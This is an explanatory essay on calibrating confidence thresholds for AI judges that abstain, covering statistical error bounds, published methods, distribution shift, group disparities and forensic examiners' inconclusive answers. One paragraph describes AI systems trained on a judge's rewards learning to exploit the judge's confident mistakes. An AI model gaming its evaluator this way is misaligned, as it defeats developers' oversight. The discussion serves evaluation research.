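A developer needs at least 59 accepted cases to certify an error rate under 5% with 95% confidence. With 58 or fewer, even a perfect judge can't be certified. The 95% confidence means that a developer who repeated the procedure with many calibration sets would certify an overly loose threshold at most 5% of the time.

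When $w$ of the $m$ accepted verdicts are wrong, the upper bound is the error rate $R$ that solves

$$\sum_{k=0}^{w}\binom{m}{k}R^k(1-R)^{m-k}=\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of a false certification, here 5%. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. One error raises the required number of cases from 59 to 93, two raise it to 124 and four to 181. In practice 59 is too few for most judges. A judge that truly errs on 2% of its accepted cases would get all 59 right only 30% of the time. With 181 cases and up to four errors, it would pass about 70% of the time.

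Here is an invented calibration set of 300 cases, again with a 5% target and 95% confidence.

| Confidence threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70 | 0 | 0% | 4.2% |
| 90% | 130 | 2 | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| 80% | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| 70% | 250 | 15 | 6.0% | 9.1% |

The developer would choose the 90% threshold, which gives 43% coverage. At 80%, the observed error rate is below the 5% target, but a judge with a true error rate above 5% could easily make only seven errors in 200.

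The order of the tests matters too. If the developer fixes the list of thresholds beforehand, starts with the strictest and stops at the first failure, the 95% confidence still holds despite the repeated testing. The procedure can certify a threshold that is too loose only if the strictest of the too-loose thresholds passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, one unlucky result early in the list ends the search, even if looser thresholds would have passed because more cases were available to test them.

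### Simulated annotators and a cascade

*Trust or Escalate*, in which Jung and colleagues pass comparisons from cheap judges to stronger ones, sets its thresholds this way. To get a confidence score, the researchers prompt the judge up to five times. Each prompt contains a few comparisons with one human annotator's verdicts, and the judge predicts how that annotator would decide the new case. The score is the average probability of the more popular verdict, so it falls when the simulated annotators disagree.

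Jung and colleagues prompted GPT-4 Turbo several times, each time with different examples of annotators' verdicts, and averaged the results. On one set of chatbot comparisons, this reduced the average gap between the judge's confidence and its actual agreement with people from about 22 percentage points to 9.5. The judge may not have been imitating individual annotators, because the gap still fell to 11.3 points when they replaced the verdicts in the prompts with coin tosses. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from averaging over prompts with different examples.

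The cascade runs from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers calibrate each judge's threshold on the cases that the cheaper judges left undecided. They divide the permitted 10% chance of failure equally among the three judges, which keeps the whole cascade's chance of failure at 10% or less.

The test of the cascade used comparisons from Chatbot Arena, with 500 calibration cases and a target of at least 85% agreement with people on accepted verdicts, which allows an error rate of at most 15%. GPT-4 Turbo without abstention disagreed with people on about 22% of comparisons and missed the target in all 1,000 random splits of the data. The cascade met the target in 91% of the splits while answering 63% of the comparisons, and only 17.5% of its accepted verdicts came from GPT-4 Turbo. Another baseline used GPT-4 Turbo alone, with the loosest threshold that kept the observed error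 rate under 15% and no added margin for chance. It answered almost as many comparisons, 61%, but met the target in only 54% of the splits.

The judge's own probabilities were also an unreliable guide. For summaries of online posts, Jung and colleagues set a target of 90% agreement. Accepting GPT-4 Turbo's verdict whenever it gave that verdict a probability of at least 90% met the target in 42% of splits, compared with 91% for the cascade. The cascade's coverage was much lower, at 56% compared with 90% for the fixed threshold.

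With five simulated annotators, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 Turbo once per comparison. Using one simulated annotator instead of five cut the cost to 66% of GPT-4 Turbo's and lowered coverage on the Chatbot Arena comparisons only slightly, from 63% to 61%.

### Asking in both orders

AI judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so a judge can be very confident for a bad reason. In *SCOPE*, Badshah and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders. Let $p_1$ be the probability it gives to answer A when A comes first, and $p_2$ the probability when A comes second. They average the two and compute the entropy:

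$$\bar p=\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}, \qquad s=-\bar p\ln\bar p-(1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p).$$

The judge compares two answers in both orders, averages its probabilities, and abstains when the entropy of the average is above a threshold. If it gives answer A a 90% probability in both orders, the entropy is 0.33. If its probability for A drops from 90% to 30% when A comes second, the average is 60% and the entropy is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69. Ranking cases by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by the averaged probability of the favored answer, so the improvement in ranking comes from the averaging. The method needs the judge's internal probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

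The rule for choosing the threshold works like a budget. At a target error rate of $\alpha$, each right verdict that the threshold accepts in the calibration set earns $\alpha$, each wrong one costs $1-\alpha$, and the total must be at least 1. With $w$ errors among $m$ accepted verdicts, this amounts to

$$\frac{w+1}{m}\le\alpha.$$

The developer in effect adds one imaginary error to the count. At a 5% target, 20 error-free verdicts are enough instead of 59. In the invented calibration set above, the 80% threshold would now pass because 8/200 is 4%, and coverage would rise from 43% to 67%.

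This method's guarantee is weaker, however, because it limits the error rate only on average over many possible calibration sets. A developer has just one calibration set, and the error rate with that set may exceed the target. When Badshah and colleagues tried the method with a 10% target on a model trained specifically to compare answers, the model's error rate on the Chatbot Arena comparisons it answered averaged 9.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points across runs. Probably close to half of the runs exceeded 10%, although part of the variation between runs comes from the limited size of the test sets.

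Even the average error rate can exceed the target if the confidence score is uninformative. The proof assumes only that calibration cases and new cases are interchangeable, but it doesn't account for the developer picking the threshold because it did well on the calibration set. Suppose a judge errs on 15% of cases regardless of its confidence. Its ten most confident calibration verdicts will all be right in about one calibration set in five, and with a 10% target the rule will then accept at least those ten. The judge will still err on 15% of the new cases it accepts. Calibration sets that make it abstain on every case can't lower that rate, since they add no accepted verdicts. In the main tests, with 1,000 calibration cases and scores that ranked errors fairly well, the accepted error rate stayed between 9.7% and 9.9%, so the problem seems small under those conditions.

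Those tests used four open-weight judges. On Chatbot Arena, the judges had error rates of 20–25% without abstention, and at the 10% target they answered 43–58% of comparisons. They answered 59–98% on RewardBench, an easier set, and 25–54% on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, which has hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, two of the judges were right only about 60% of the time without abstention. At the 10% target, those two answered 2% and 11% of comparisons.

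Badshah and colleagues also compared *SCOPE* with *Trust or Escalate* on MT-Bench. *SCOPE* had higher coverage for all four judges, and the largest gap was 54% to 17%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because their version of *Trust or Escalate* left out the cascade. It also counted the votes of five simulated annotators, which allows only three confidence levels, while Jung and colleagues average probabilities. Some of the extra coverage also reflects *SCOPE*'s weaker guarantee, as in the invented example.

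### Searching the web before abstaining

A judge can avoid some abstentions by looking up a fact it lacks. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a judge is given a factual question and another model's answer, but no reference answer. The judge first decides from memory whether the answer is correct. If its confidence is below a first threshold, the system searches the web using the question, shows the judge the top three results and asks again. The judge abstains if its new confidence is below a second threshold.

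The researchers set both thresholds together on 1,000 calibration cases, using the Clopper–Pearson bound at 95% confidence. At a target error rate of 20%, the search raised the coverage of one judge, Qwen3-8B, from 7% to 82% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, the coverage of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 40% to 85%. The gains were smaller when a stronger model had written the answers, with the best judge reaching 53% coverage on HotpotQA.

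The search results account for less of this gain than the paper suggests. In one control condition, the judge received the second prompt with the space for search results left empty. Qwen3-8B's coverage on HotpotQA was 5% from memory alone, 57% in the control and 74% with real results, so about three quarters of the increase came from rewording the prompt. This may be because a judge given no evidence marks more answers wrong, and many of the answers were wrong. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the figures were 59%, 83% and 100%, so the search results again added 17 points over the control.

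Much of the improvement came from better verdicts, and abstention added little. On Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B misjudged 46% of the answers when it relied on memory and 21% when it saw search results for all of them. Abstaining on 18% of the cases then lowered the error rate among the verdicts it gave to about 18%. With a target error rate of 5%, it abstained on all or nearly all of the cases in that set.

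| System and test | Target error rate | Error rate without abstention | Coverage | When the target holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust or Escalate*: cascade, Chatbot Arena | 15% | 22% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 63% | For at least 90% of calibration sets |
| *SCOPE*: Llama-3.1-70B, Chatbot Arena | 10% | 20% | 58% | On average over calibration sets |
| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*: Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 20% | 46% from memory, 21% with search | 82% | For at least 95% of calibration sets, if the thresholds are fixed beforehand |

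### Why searching weakens the guarantee

The condition in the last row matters because Badshah and colleagues did not fix their two thresholds beforehand. They tried every pair of confidence values found in the calibration set, up to a million pairs, and kept the one with the highest coverage among those that passed. Each test has a 5% chance of passing a pair that is slightly too loose. In 20 independent tests of such pairs, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. Neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same cases, so the real risk is much smaller than a million independent tests would imply, but it is no longer 5%.

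The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With a million pairs, the minimum number of error-free verdicts needed for a 5% error-rate target rises from 59 to 328. Badshah and colleagues report that, at the 20% target, the correction reduced Qwen3-8B's coverage from 100% to 93% on TriviaQA, from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions. They consider it far too strict for overlapping thresholds and use pairs chosen without it for their main results, noting that the error rate stayed under the target in every test.

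That is reasonable evidence that the uncorrected method works on these four benchmarks, but it is not a proof. A developer could keep more of both by treating the judge with and without search as two judges in a cascade. *Trust or Escalate* calibrates one judge at a time, from strict thresholds to loose ones, and divides its permitted chance of failure by three. With two judges, the developer would divide by two, and the minimum for a 5% target would be 72 verdicts.

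### What the target error rate leaves out

*Trust or Escalate* and *SCOPE* define an error as a disagreement with human verdicts. If people and the judge both prefer a long, confident answer to a correct one, the judge's verdict counts as correct in the calibration set. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* uses a reference that is closer to the truth, since it starts from known answers, but another language model labels whether an answer matches them. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, Natural Questions and a 15% target, coverage was 56% under the labelling model's labels and zero when an answer counted as correct only if it matched the known one exactly.

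Random mistakes in the reference labels make the judge look worse than it is, whereas mistakes the judge shares make it look better. Badshah and colleagues tested the effect of random mistakes on *SCOPE* by reversing some of the human verdicts in the calibration set. With 5% reversed, the coverage of Llama-3.1-70B on Chatbot Arena fell from 58% to 33%. With 10% reversed, it fell to 6%, while the true error rate among the accepted verdicts dropped to 2%. At that level, even a perfect judge would appear to be wrong 10% of the time, which is all the error the target allows. Developers with a strict error target therefore need very accurate labels, which may not exist for subjective questions.

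The target error rate is also an average over accepted cases. An average of 5% could mean 1% on nine tenths of them and 41% on the rest. Someone who relies on a single accepted verdict, such as a moderator deleting a comment, can't infer that this verdict has a 95% chance of being right.

A judge can be accurate enough on average and still get a comparison between two systems wrong. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives the example of a new system that passes a test on 65% of tasks, 2 points more than the old one. The judge's errors shrink that gain to 1.7 points even if it treats both systems alike. If it also recognises good outputs from the new system 3 points less often than those from the old one, the new system loses another 1.95 points (3% of 65%) and appears 0.25 points worse than the old one. A threshold that keeps the overall error rate under 5% does not prevent this,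 because it doesn't control how the errors are divided between the two systems.

The guarantee doesn't cover abstained cases. In *Trust or Escalate*, these were harder for people too. On average, 81.5% of the three to five annotators sided with the majority on abstained comparisons, compared with 90.2% on accepted ones. But 81.5% is well above the 69–75% that coin tosses would produce with so few annotators, so people often shared a view where the cascade gave no verdict.

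These guarantees cover a narrow range of tasks. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) notes that earlier guarantees for AI judges were limited to choosing between two answers, so a judge that ranks five answers needs a different method. *SCOPE* also removed ties from its data, although in practice two answers are often equally good.

### When the cases change

All three guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration set, though some differences do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on the outputs of one group of chatbots and tested it on those of another. It still met an 85% agreement target in 91% of the splits, though coverage fell from 63% to 55%. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* repeated its web searches about three months later. Fewer than half of the pages in the top three results were the same, but the error rate stayed below the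 target.

Other changes break the guarantee. When Badshah and colleagues calibrated *SCOPE* on RewardBench and applied the threshold to the harder comparisons of MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena, the error rate among accepted comparisons was 15–20% instead of 10%. One judge accepted 98% of the comparisons and was wrong on a fifth of them, almost the same result as if it had never been allowed to abstain. Calibrating on harder cases and testing on easier ones kept error rates at 4–7%, but the judges abstained more than necessary.

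*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested more kinds of change on two small language models that choose from a list of options. The new tasks included sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories, unfamiliar exam questions, and familiar questions with the options reordered or reworded. Each model took 27 tests, one for each combination of nine changed tasks and three training runs. The researchers had used other tasks to certify confidence thresholds meant to keep the error rate within 10%. When the confidence score was the model's highest probability, the smaller model's error rate exceeded 10% in 15 tests and the larger model's in 5. A score that also took account of the number of options and the margin between the top two reduced these counts to 5 and 3.

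They also deleted the correct option from some questions, leaving only wrong answers. With the better score, the larger model still answered 83% of them. An AI judge could face the same problem when both answers in a pair are bad. Saeed and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar inputs and apply a stricter threshold to them, but this changed little. They say that no guarantee is possible for changes nobody has seen, and instead report how often the target was missed.

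A confidence threshold is particularly hard to keep calibrated when developers train an AI system on the judge's verdicts. The training rewards outputs that the judge confidently accepts, including those it accepts by mistake, and a more capable system will tend to find more of these mistakes. A threshold calibrated on outputs from before training may be much too low by the end. Developers who use the judge's acceptance as a reward should recalibrate on fresh outputs as training goes on.

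### Groups that lose out

A confidence threshold can lower the average error rate while widening the gaps in error rate between groups. Jones and colleagues (2020) found this in classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low, in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They call the failure insidious because abstention appears to be working unless someone checks the groups separately.

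Suppose an AI judge marks 1,000 student essays, 800 by native English speakers and 200 by non-native speakers, and relies too much on fluent prose as a sign of good reasoning.

| | Error rate on all essays | Essays accepted | Wrong among accepted | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 10% | 500 of 800 | 10 | 2% |
| Other students | 30% | 50 of 200 | 15 | 30% |
| Everyone | 14% | 550 of 1,000 | 25 | 4.5% |

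The threshold lowers the average error rate from 14% to 4.5%, but it widens the gap between native speakers and other students from 20 points to 28. The judge abstains on most of its mistakes about native speakers because it is unsure of them. Its mistakes about the other students come from a misleading cue, so it is as confident in them as in its correct verdicts. The threshold accepts a quarter of the wrong verdicts and a quarter of the correct ones, which leaves their error rate at 30%. The judge also gives verdicts to a smaller share of these students than of native speakers.

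Jones and colleagues found that abstention works much better when a model is about equally accurate for every group before it abstains. According to a later survey, *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), accuracy without abstention strongly indicates how large the disparity will be. The survey says Jones and colleagues addressed the disparity with a training method that aims to do well on the worst-off group. This evidence comes from classifiers, and AI judges may behave differently. But AI judges can also be misled, for example by the order and length of the answers, and developers can easily check a judge's accuracy by group before adding a threshold.

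More recent work that Saeed and colleagues cite confirms that a method can keep the error rate within a limit for a whole population but exceed it within some groups. That work sets a separate limit for each group, which protects the groups a developer thinks of but requires more labels. With 20 subjects and a 5% error limit, each subject needs at least 59 accepted cases without an error, or 1,180 in total. If the developer wants 95% confidence that all 20 limits hold at once, the standard correction raises this to 117 each, or 2,340 in total.

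### A limited guarantee or none

Forced choice arguably shares nearly all these weaknesses. A judge that answers every case also learns people's biases, makes more mistakes about some groups and does worse on unfamiliar cases. If nobody has measured its error rate, the developer doesn't even know how often it is wrong on average. GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with people on more than a fifth of the Chatbot Arena comparisons, and a developer couldn't have learned this from its individual verdicts. When a method states its target and the conditions under which it holds, the developer can at least check them.

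This is a good argument against forcing a judge to answer every case when its accuracy hasn't been measured, but a developer who has 500 labelled cases for calibration could also use them to measure a judge that never abstains. That is the better use for some purposes, such as estimating the difference in pass rates between two systems. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* shows that if the judge is equally accurate on both systems, dividing the observed difference by a known factor recovers the true one. This keeps every case in the sample. A threshold is more useful when each verdict has its own consequences, as when a developer builds a training set or a website removes comments, because correcting the average can't fix individual mistakes.

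The stronger objection to a guarantee is that people may forget its conditions. If a report gives only "at most 5% errors", readers may apply the figure to abstained cases, new systems and single verdicts. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing the coverage, the source of the reference verdicts and the calibration date next to the error limit. They can also have people label a random sample of current accepted verdicts each month. If a sample of 181 contains no more than four errors, the developer has new evidence that the judge meets the 5% limit on current cases.

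## How abstentions can hide the hardest cases

A monthly check of accepted verdicts leaves out the cases on which the judge abstained, which are usually harder. So the error rate on accepted verdicts can be accurate even though the overseer would do much worse across all cases. How much worse depends on why the verdicts are missing.

### Three kinds of missing verdicts

The rater in the earlier example received 1,000 comparisons, abstained on 200 and made 16 mistakes in the other 800, an error rate of 2%. Suppose first that the rater had instead decided all 1,000, but a server fault deleted 200 verdicts by chance. These verdicts are missing completely at random, because the chance of losing a verdict doesn't depend on the case or the verdict itself. The remaining 800 are a fair sample, so 2% is still a good estimate of the rater's error rate on all 1,000.

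Now suppose that half of the comparisons are about cooking and half about contract law. The rater decides 450 of the cooking comparisons with 2 mistakes and 350 of the legal ones with 14. If the abstentions within each subject are a random selection, statisticians call the verdicts "missing at random". This confusing term means that the chance of a missing verdict depends only on things the developer has recorded, such as the subject. The developer can then correct for the abstentions. The error rates are 0.4% for cooking and 4% for law, and each subject makes up half of the comparisons, so the estimated error rate for all 1,000 is 2.2%.

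This correction fails if the rater abstained mostly on the legal comparisons they would have got wrong. The remaining legal comparisons are then easier than the missing ones, and giving them more weight can't make up for that. Statisticians call the missing verdicts "not missing at random", or the missingness "informative", because whether a verdict is missing depends on what the verdict, or its error, would have been.

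The statistician Donald Rubin first formalised these distinctions in 1976, and Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, apply them to tests of forensic examiners. In simplified form, let $M$ be 1 if a verdict is missing, let $Y$ be 1 if the verdict would have been wrong, and let $X$ stand for everything the developer has recorded about the case and the overseer. Verdicts are missing completely at random if

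$$P(M \mid X, Y) = P(M),$$

and missing at random if

$$P(M \mid X, Y) = P(M \mid X).$$

If neither equation holds, the missingness is informative.

Abstentions are usually informative, and useful ones almost have to be, because an overseer that follows Chow's rule withholds the verdicts most likely to be wrong. The better an overseer is at choosing when to abstain, the less its error rate on the cases it judges reveals about the cases it skips. The physicians in the MedQADE test fit this pattern, abstaining five times as often on the hardest questions as on the easiest.

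Missing answers can be informative even when nobody is trying to avoid a mistake. Khan and Carriquiry report that researchers who run forensic studies often say answers are missing because participants were too busy. But a busy participant may choose to answer the easier items because they take less time.

### How large the overall error could be

Let $C$ be the coverage, $a$ the accepted error rate, and $b$ the error rate that the overseer would have had on the abstained cases under forced choice. The error rate on all cases is then

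$$C\,a + (1-C)\,b.$$

The rater's overall error rate is $0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2\,b$, where $b$ is the unobserved error rate the rater would have had on the abstained comparisons. If the rater would have got all of those right, the overall error rate is 1.6%. If the rater would have got them all wrong, it is 21.6%. The gap between these limits always equals the abstention rate, here 20 percentage points, so collecting more comparisons with the same coverage doesn't shrink it.

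Assumptions can narrow the range. A rater who guesses between two answers is wrong about half the time, which lowers the upper limit to 11.6% unless something in the answers misleads the rater. If $b$ is 35%, the overall error rate is 8.6%, more than four times the accepted error rate. A $b$ of 35% is plausible, since the AI judge in Jain and colleagues' study was wrong on almost 40% of the sentences it was least confident about.

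Suppose a second rater decides all 1,000 comparisons and makes 60 mistakes. That is a 6% error rate, three times the first rater's 2%, so the first rater looks more accurate. But the first rater would have made 86 mistakes if forced to decide every comparison, so a developer who needs a verdict on all of them should prefer the second. A fairer test would compare the two raters' mistakes on the 800 comparisons that the first one decided.

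The developer can also estimate $b$ directly. To do so, they ask the first rater for a verdict on a random 50 of the 200 abstained comparisons and have specialists establish the answers. If 18 of the 50 verdicts are wrong, $b$ probably lies between 23% and 51%, and the overall error rate between about 6% and 12%. Estimating $b$ is easier with an AI judge that abstains below a confidence threshold, because the developer can look up the discarded verdicts in the calibration set and count the wrong ones.

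### Bullets and cartridge cases

The best-documented human case comes from crime laboratories. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, describe how a firearms examiner decides whether a cartridge case from a crime scene came from a suspect's gun. The examiner first checks features determined by the type of gun, such as calibre. If these match, the examiner compares the fine marks left by microscopic imperfections in the individual gun. The examiner reports an "identification" (the suspect's gun fired the cartridge) if the marks are similar enough, or an "elimination" (a different gun fired it) if they differ enough. Otherwise the examiner answers "inconclusive", which is an abstention because it makes no claim about which gun was used.

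In 2016 a council of scientific advisers to the US president recommended testing such methods with "black-box" studies. In these studies, examiners judge many pairs of items, and the researchers know which pairs share a source. The results matter in court because American judges consider a method's error rate when deciding whether to admit expert testimony.

*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports one of the largest of these studies, which the FBI ran with the Ames Laboratory. In the study, 173 volunteers made 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. The estimated false positive rate for bullets, meaning the share of pairs from different guns that examiners attributed to the same gun, was 0.66%. But examiners answered "inconclusive" on 65% of the bullet pairs from different guns, according to counts reproduced in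 *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022).

### Four ways to score an inconclusive

Suppose examiners judge pairs from different guns and return $d$ false identifications, $e$ inconclusives and $f$ correct eliminations. Luby and Kadane (2025) compare four formulas for the false positive rate in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*. They apply each formula separately to examiners who made at least one elimination based on fine marks and to examiners who never did. The table gives the first group's rates for bullets, alongside rates for all examiners calculated from Dorfman and Valliant's counts.

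| Inconclusives count as | False positive rate | Examiners who made eliminations | All examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $d/(d+e+f)$ | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Ignored | $d/(d+f)$ | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Half credit | $(d+\tfrac12 e)/(d+e+f)$ | about 30% | about 33% |
| Wrong | $(d+e)/(d+e+f)$ | 58% | 66% |

The examiners as a group made the same 20 mistakes in every row. Counting inconclusives as correct gives the lower limit on the overall error rate, and counting them as wrong gives the upper limit. US guidance on diagnostic tests in effect recommends reporting both. Ignoring inconclusives gives the accepted error rate. Giving them half credit assumes that everyone who abstained would otherwise have tossed a coin. Forensic studies nearly always publish the figure that counts inconclusives as correct, which is the lowest of the four.

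For examiners who never made an elimination from fine marks, the false positive rate is 0.4% if inconclusives count as correct and 100% if they are left out. Laboratory rules may explain this. Many laboratories do not allow such eliminations, according to professional guidelines quoted in *The Neglected Error* (Cuellar, 2025). The FBI's laboratory requires access to a gun of the same make and model first, although its staff did not take part in the study. When a pair comes from different guns, an examiner who follows a rule like this can only call it inconclusive or make a mistake.

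AI developers could cause the same problem with their rating instructions. If raters may mark a reply "harmful" but never "harmless", they will either abstain or make an error on every harmless reply. Neither 0.4% nor 100% would measure how well those raters recognise harm.

The scoring rule matters much less when abstentions are rare. In a handwriting study, examiners judged 3,713 pairs of samples by different writers and wrongly attributed 114 of them (3.1%) to the same writer. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that this calculation in effect counted inconclusives as correct, and that the rate was 3.6% without them. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they had counted inconclusives as neither errors nor correct answers, and had also reported the rate without them. Only about 15% of these verdicts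 were inconclusive, so excluding them raised the rate by half a percentage point.

### Difficulty that only the abstentions reveal

In Guyll and colleagues' study, 228 examiners made 1,811 comparisons of cartridge cases. They reached a conclusion on 1,429 and were wrong on six of those. When the pair came from different guns, examiners correctly said so in 99.1% of the comparisons on which they reached a conclusion, but in only 63.5% of all such comparisons, because they answered "inconclusive" on 35.9%. For pairs from the same gun, counting the inconclusive answers lowered the share of correct identifications only from 99.9% to 93.4%.

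The study used two models of pistol, a Beretta that typically leaves few marks and a HiPoint that leaves more. Pairs from the same gun were harder to identify for the Beretta, but the difference showed up almost entirely in abstentions rather than errors. Examiners answered "inconclusive" on 12.4% of the same-gun Beretta pairs and 0.7% of the same-gun HiPoint pairs. When they did reach a conclusion on these pairs, they were right 99.8% of the time for the Beretta and always right for the HiPoint. With the inconclusive answers included in the total, they correctly identified 87.4% of the Beretta pairs and 99.3% of the HiPoint pairs.

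*How to make better forensic decisions* explains abstentions with two cut-offs on a scale of similarity. The examiner declares a match above the upper cut-off, rules one out below the lower cut-off, and abstains in between, where noise most limits accuracy. *A call for open science in forensics* objects that examiners each set these cut-offs in their own way, which directly affects their measured accuracy. Of two equally skilled examiners, the one who abstains more readily will have the lower error rate.

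Inconclusives are also evidence about the right answer. If half of all pairs came from the same gun, 76% of the inconclusive Beretta pairs and 98% of the inconclusive HiPoint pairs would come from different guns. A jury that treated an inconclusive as neutral would therefore overlook evidence that may favour the defendant.

The direction can differ between fields. Luby and Kadane also reanalysed a 2011 study in which 169 examiners compared fingerprints. The examiners failed to reach a conclusion 2.2 times as often when the prints came from the same finger as when they came from different fingers. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that the outputs their overseers abstain on are mostly bad, or mostly good, without checking some of them.

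### Whether an inconclusive can be an error

An examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would have an error rate of zero under the usual scoring. Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich made this point in 2020 and argued that some inconclusive answers should count as errors. As Dorfman and Valliant summarise the proposal, an examiner should decide when a pair's marks are clear enough and abstain when they are too vague, and doing the opposite in either case is an error. Dror and Scurich suggest letting a panel of experts, or the majority of examiners in the study, settle which pairs are clear.

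Dorfman and Valliant describe a more objective version. Suppose a machine measures how similar the marks on two bullets are, and researchers know how often each degree of similarity occurs when the bullets come from the same gun and when they don't. The ratio of these two frequencies shows how strongly the marks favour one answer. They suggest 8 as a possible cut-off. "Inconclusive" is justified if the marks favour neither answer by more than a factor of 8, and is a procedural error otherwise. When both answers are equally likely beforehand, a ratio of 8 makes one of them 89% likely, so this is Chow's rule with $c$ at about 0.11.

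The study had no such measure for its bullets, so Dorfman and Valliant treat the inconclusives as potential errors, which puts the error rate for bullets from different guns between 0.7% and 66.2%. They accept that most inconclusives in real casework reflect the limits of the material and aren't errors. But they doubt that examiners abstain in the same way in a study, when they know they are being tested.

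Hal Arkes and Jonathan Koehler argued the opposite in 2021. In their view, an inconclusive is a statement that the evidence is insufficient, and no fact about the gun can make it correct or incorrect. Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2021), in *Forensic science and the principle of excluded middle*, call an erroneous inconclusive a contradiction in terms, because two bullets either came from the same gun or did not, and there is no third possibility against which to check an answer of "inconclusive". Guyll and colleagues note that the panel proposal can also have absurd results. An examiner who correctly identifies the gun could be wrong by the panel's standard, and the panel could be confident and mistaken.

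Biedermann and Kotsoglou seem right about the logic, but their answer to the examiner who always abstains is less convincing. They say such an examiner would be useless and soon out of business. But a slightly overcautious examiner would keep working, and they concede that milder overuse of abstention also lowers the error rate artificially. They fairly describe this as a lack of assertiveness rather than a lack of accuracy, but a court that hears only the error rate won't learn about it.

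*Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (2024), by Swofford, Lund and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, offers a way to respect both concerns. It separates a method's performance from an examiner's conformance to it. Performance is how well the method's answers distinguish same-source pairs from different-source pairs. Conformance is whether the examiner followed the method's procedure. An examiner who abstains on a clear pair may have broken the procedure without saying anything false about the gun.

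To show how well a method performs, Swofford and colleagues want studies to publish the rate of every answer for both kinds of pair, in a table of two rows and three columns. They imagine one method that always answers "inconclusive" and another that is always right. Both have false positive and false negative rates of zero, so readers need the full table to tell them apart.

The same distinction would help with human raters. Suppose the instructions tell raters to abstain if they are less than 75% sure, and one rater abstains on a comparison that any careful reader could settle in a minute. The developer should keep the accepted error rate and address the lapse through training or supervision. This requires a specific rule, because a "cannot judge" button with no guidance gives the developer no standard for judging its use. *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as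 They Are Said to Be?* argues that formal decision analysis can define an inconclusive decision as precisely as an identification or an exclusion.

### Cautious examiners or hard pairs

Luby and Kadane look at the pattern of inconclusives across a whole study rather than scoring each one. They imagine two small studies, each with eight examiners, four pairs and an inconclusive rate of 25%.

| | Two cautious examiners | One hard pair |
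|---|---|---|
| Each examiner's inconclusive rate | 100% for two, 0% for six | 25% for all eight |
| Each pair's inconclusive rate | 25% for all four | 100% for one, 0% for three |
| Variance between examiners | 0.19 | 0 |
| Variance between pairs | 0 | 0.19 |
| Share attributed to examiners | 100% | 0% |

Where two examiners always abstain and six never do, the inconclusives plainly depend on who is judging. Where everyone abstains on the same pair, they depend on the pair, and the people who chose it are responsible. Real studies fall in between. If $\sigma^2_E$ is the variance of the inconclusive rate between examiners and $\sigma^2_P$ the variance between pairs, Luby and Kadane attribute to examiners the share

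$$r = \frac{\sigma^2_E}{\sigma^2_E + \sigma^2_P}.$$

They then add this share of the inconclusives to the known errors and call the result a "failure rate".

The raw variances can mislead when examiners see different pairs. In the bullet study, some examiners judged as few as three pairs from the same gun, and anyone who happened to receive three hard ones would look cautious. Luby and Kadane therefore borrow a model from standardised testing, in which the chance that examiner $i$ reaches a conclusion on pair $j$ is

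$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i+\zeta_j)}}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the examiner's readiness to decide and $\zeta_j$ is how easy the pair is to decide. An examiner with $\theta = 1$ decides a pair with $\zeta = 1$ about 88% of the time and a pair with $\zeta = -3$ about 12% of the time. Using the variances of $\theta$ and $\zeta$ instead of the raw variances in the formula for $r$ accounts for some examiners having received harder pairs than others.

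| Study | Reported error rate | Inconclusives attributed to examiners | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, same finger | 7.5% | 7% | 10.6% |
| Fingerprints, different fingers | 0.1% | 20% | 4.2% |
| Bullets, same gun | 3.6% | 37% | 11.6% |
| Bullets, different guns | 0.8% | 87% | 50.7% |

The bullet figures are for examiners who made eliminations. Fingerprint examiners largely agreed on which prints were too poor to decide, but when two bullets came from different guns, the answer depended far more on the examiner than on the bullets. *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* likewise found large differences in inconclusive rates between regions with different norms for training and reporting.

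A failure rate of 50.7% means that examiners often failed to reach the right answer in cases where other examiners might have reached it. It doesn't mean that they would have been wrong half the time if they had been forced to choose. The rate also depends on how other examiners behave. If every examiner were equally overcautious about the same pairs, $r$ would be zero and the failures would be attributed entirely to the pairs. If most examiners were willing to guess, a careful one who abstained would add to the failure rate.

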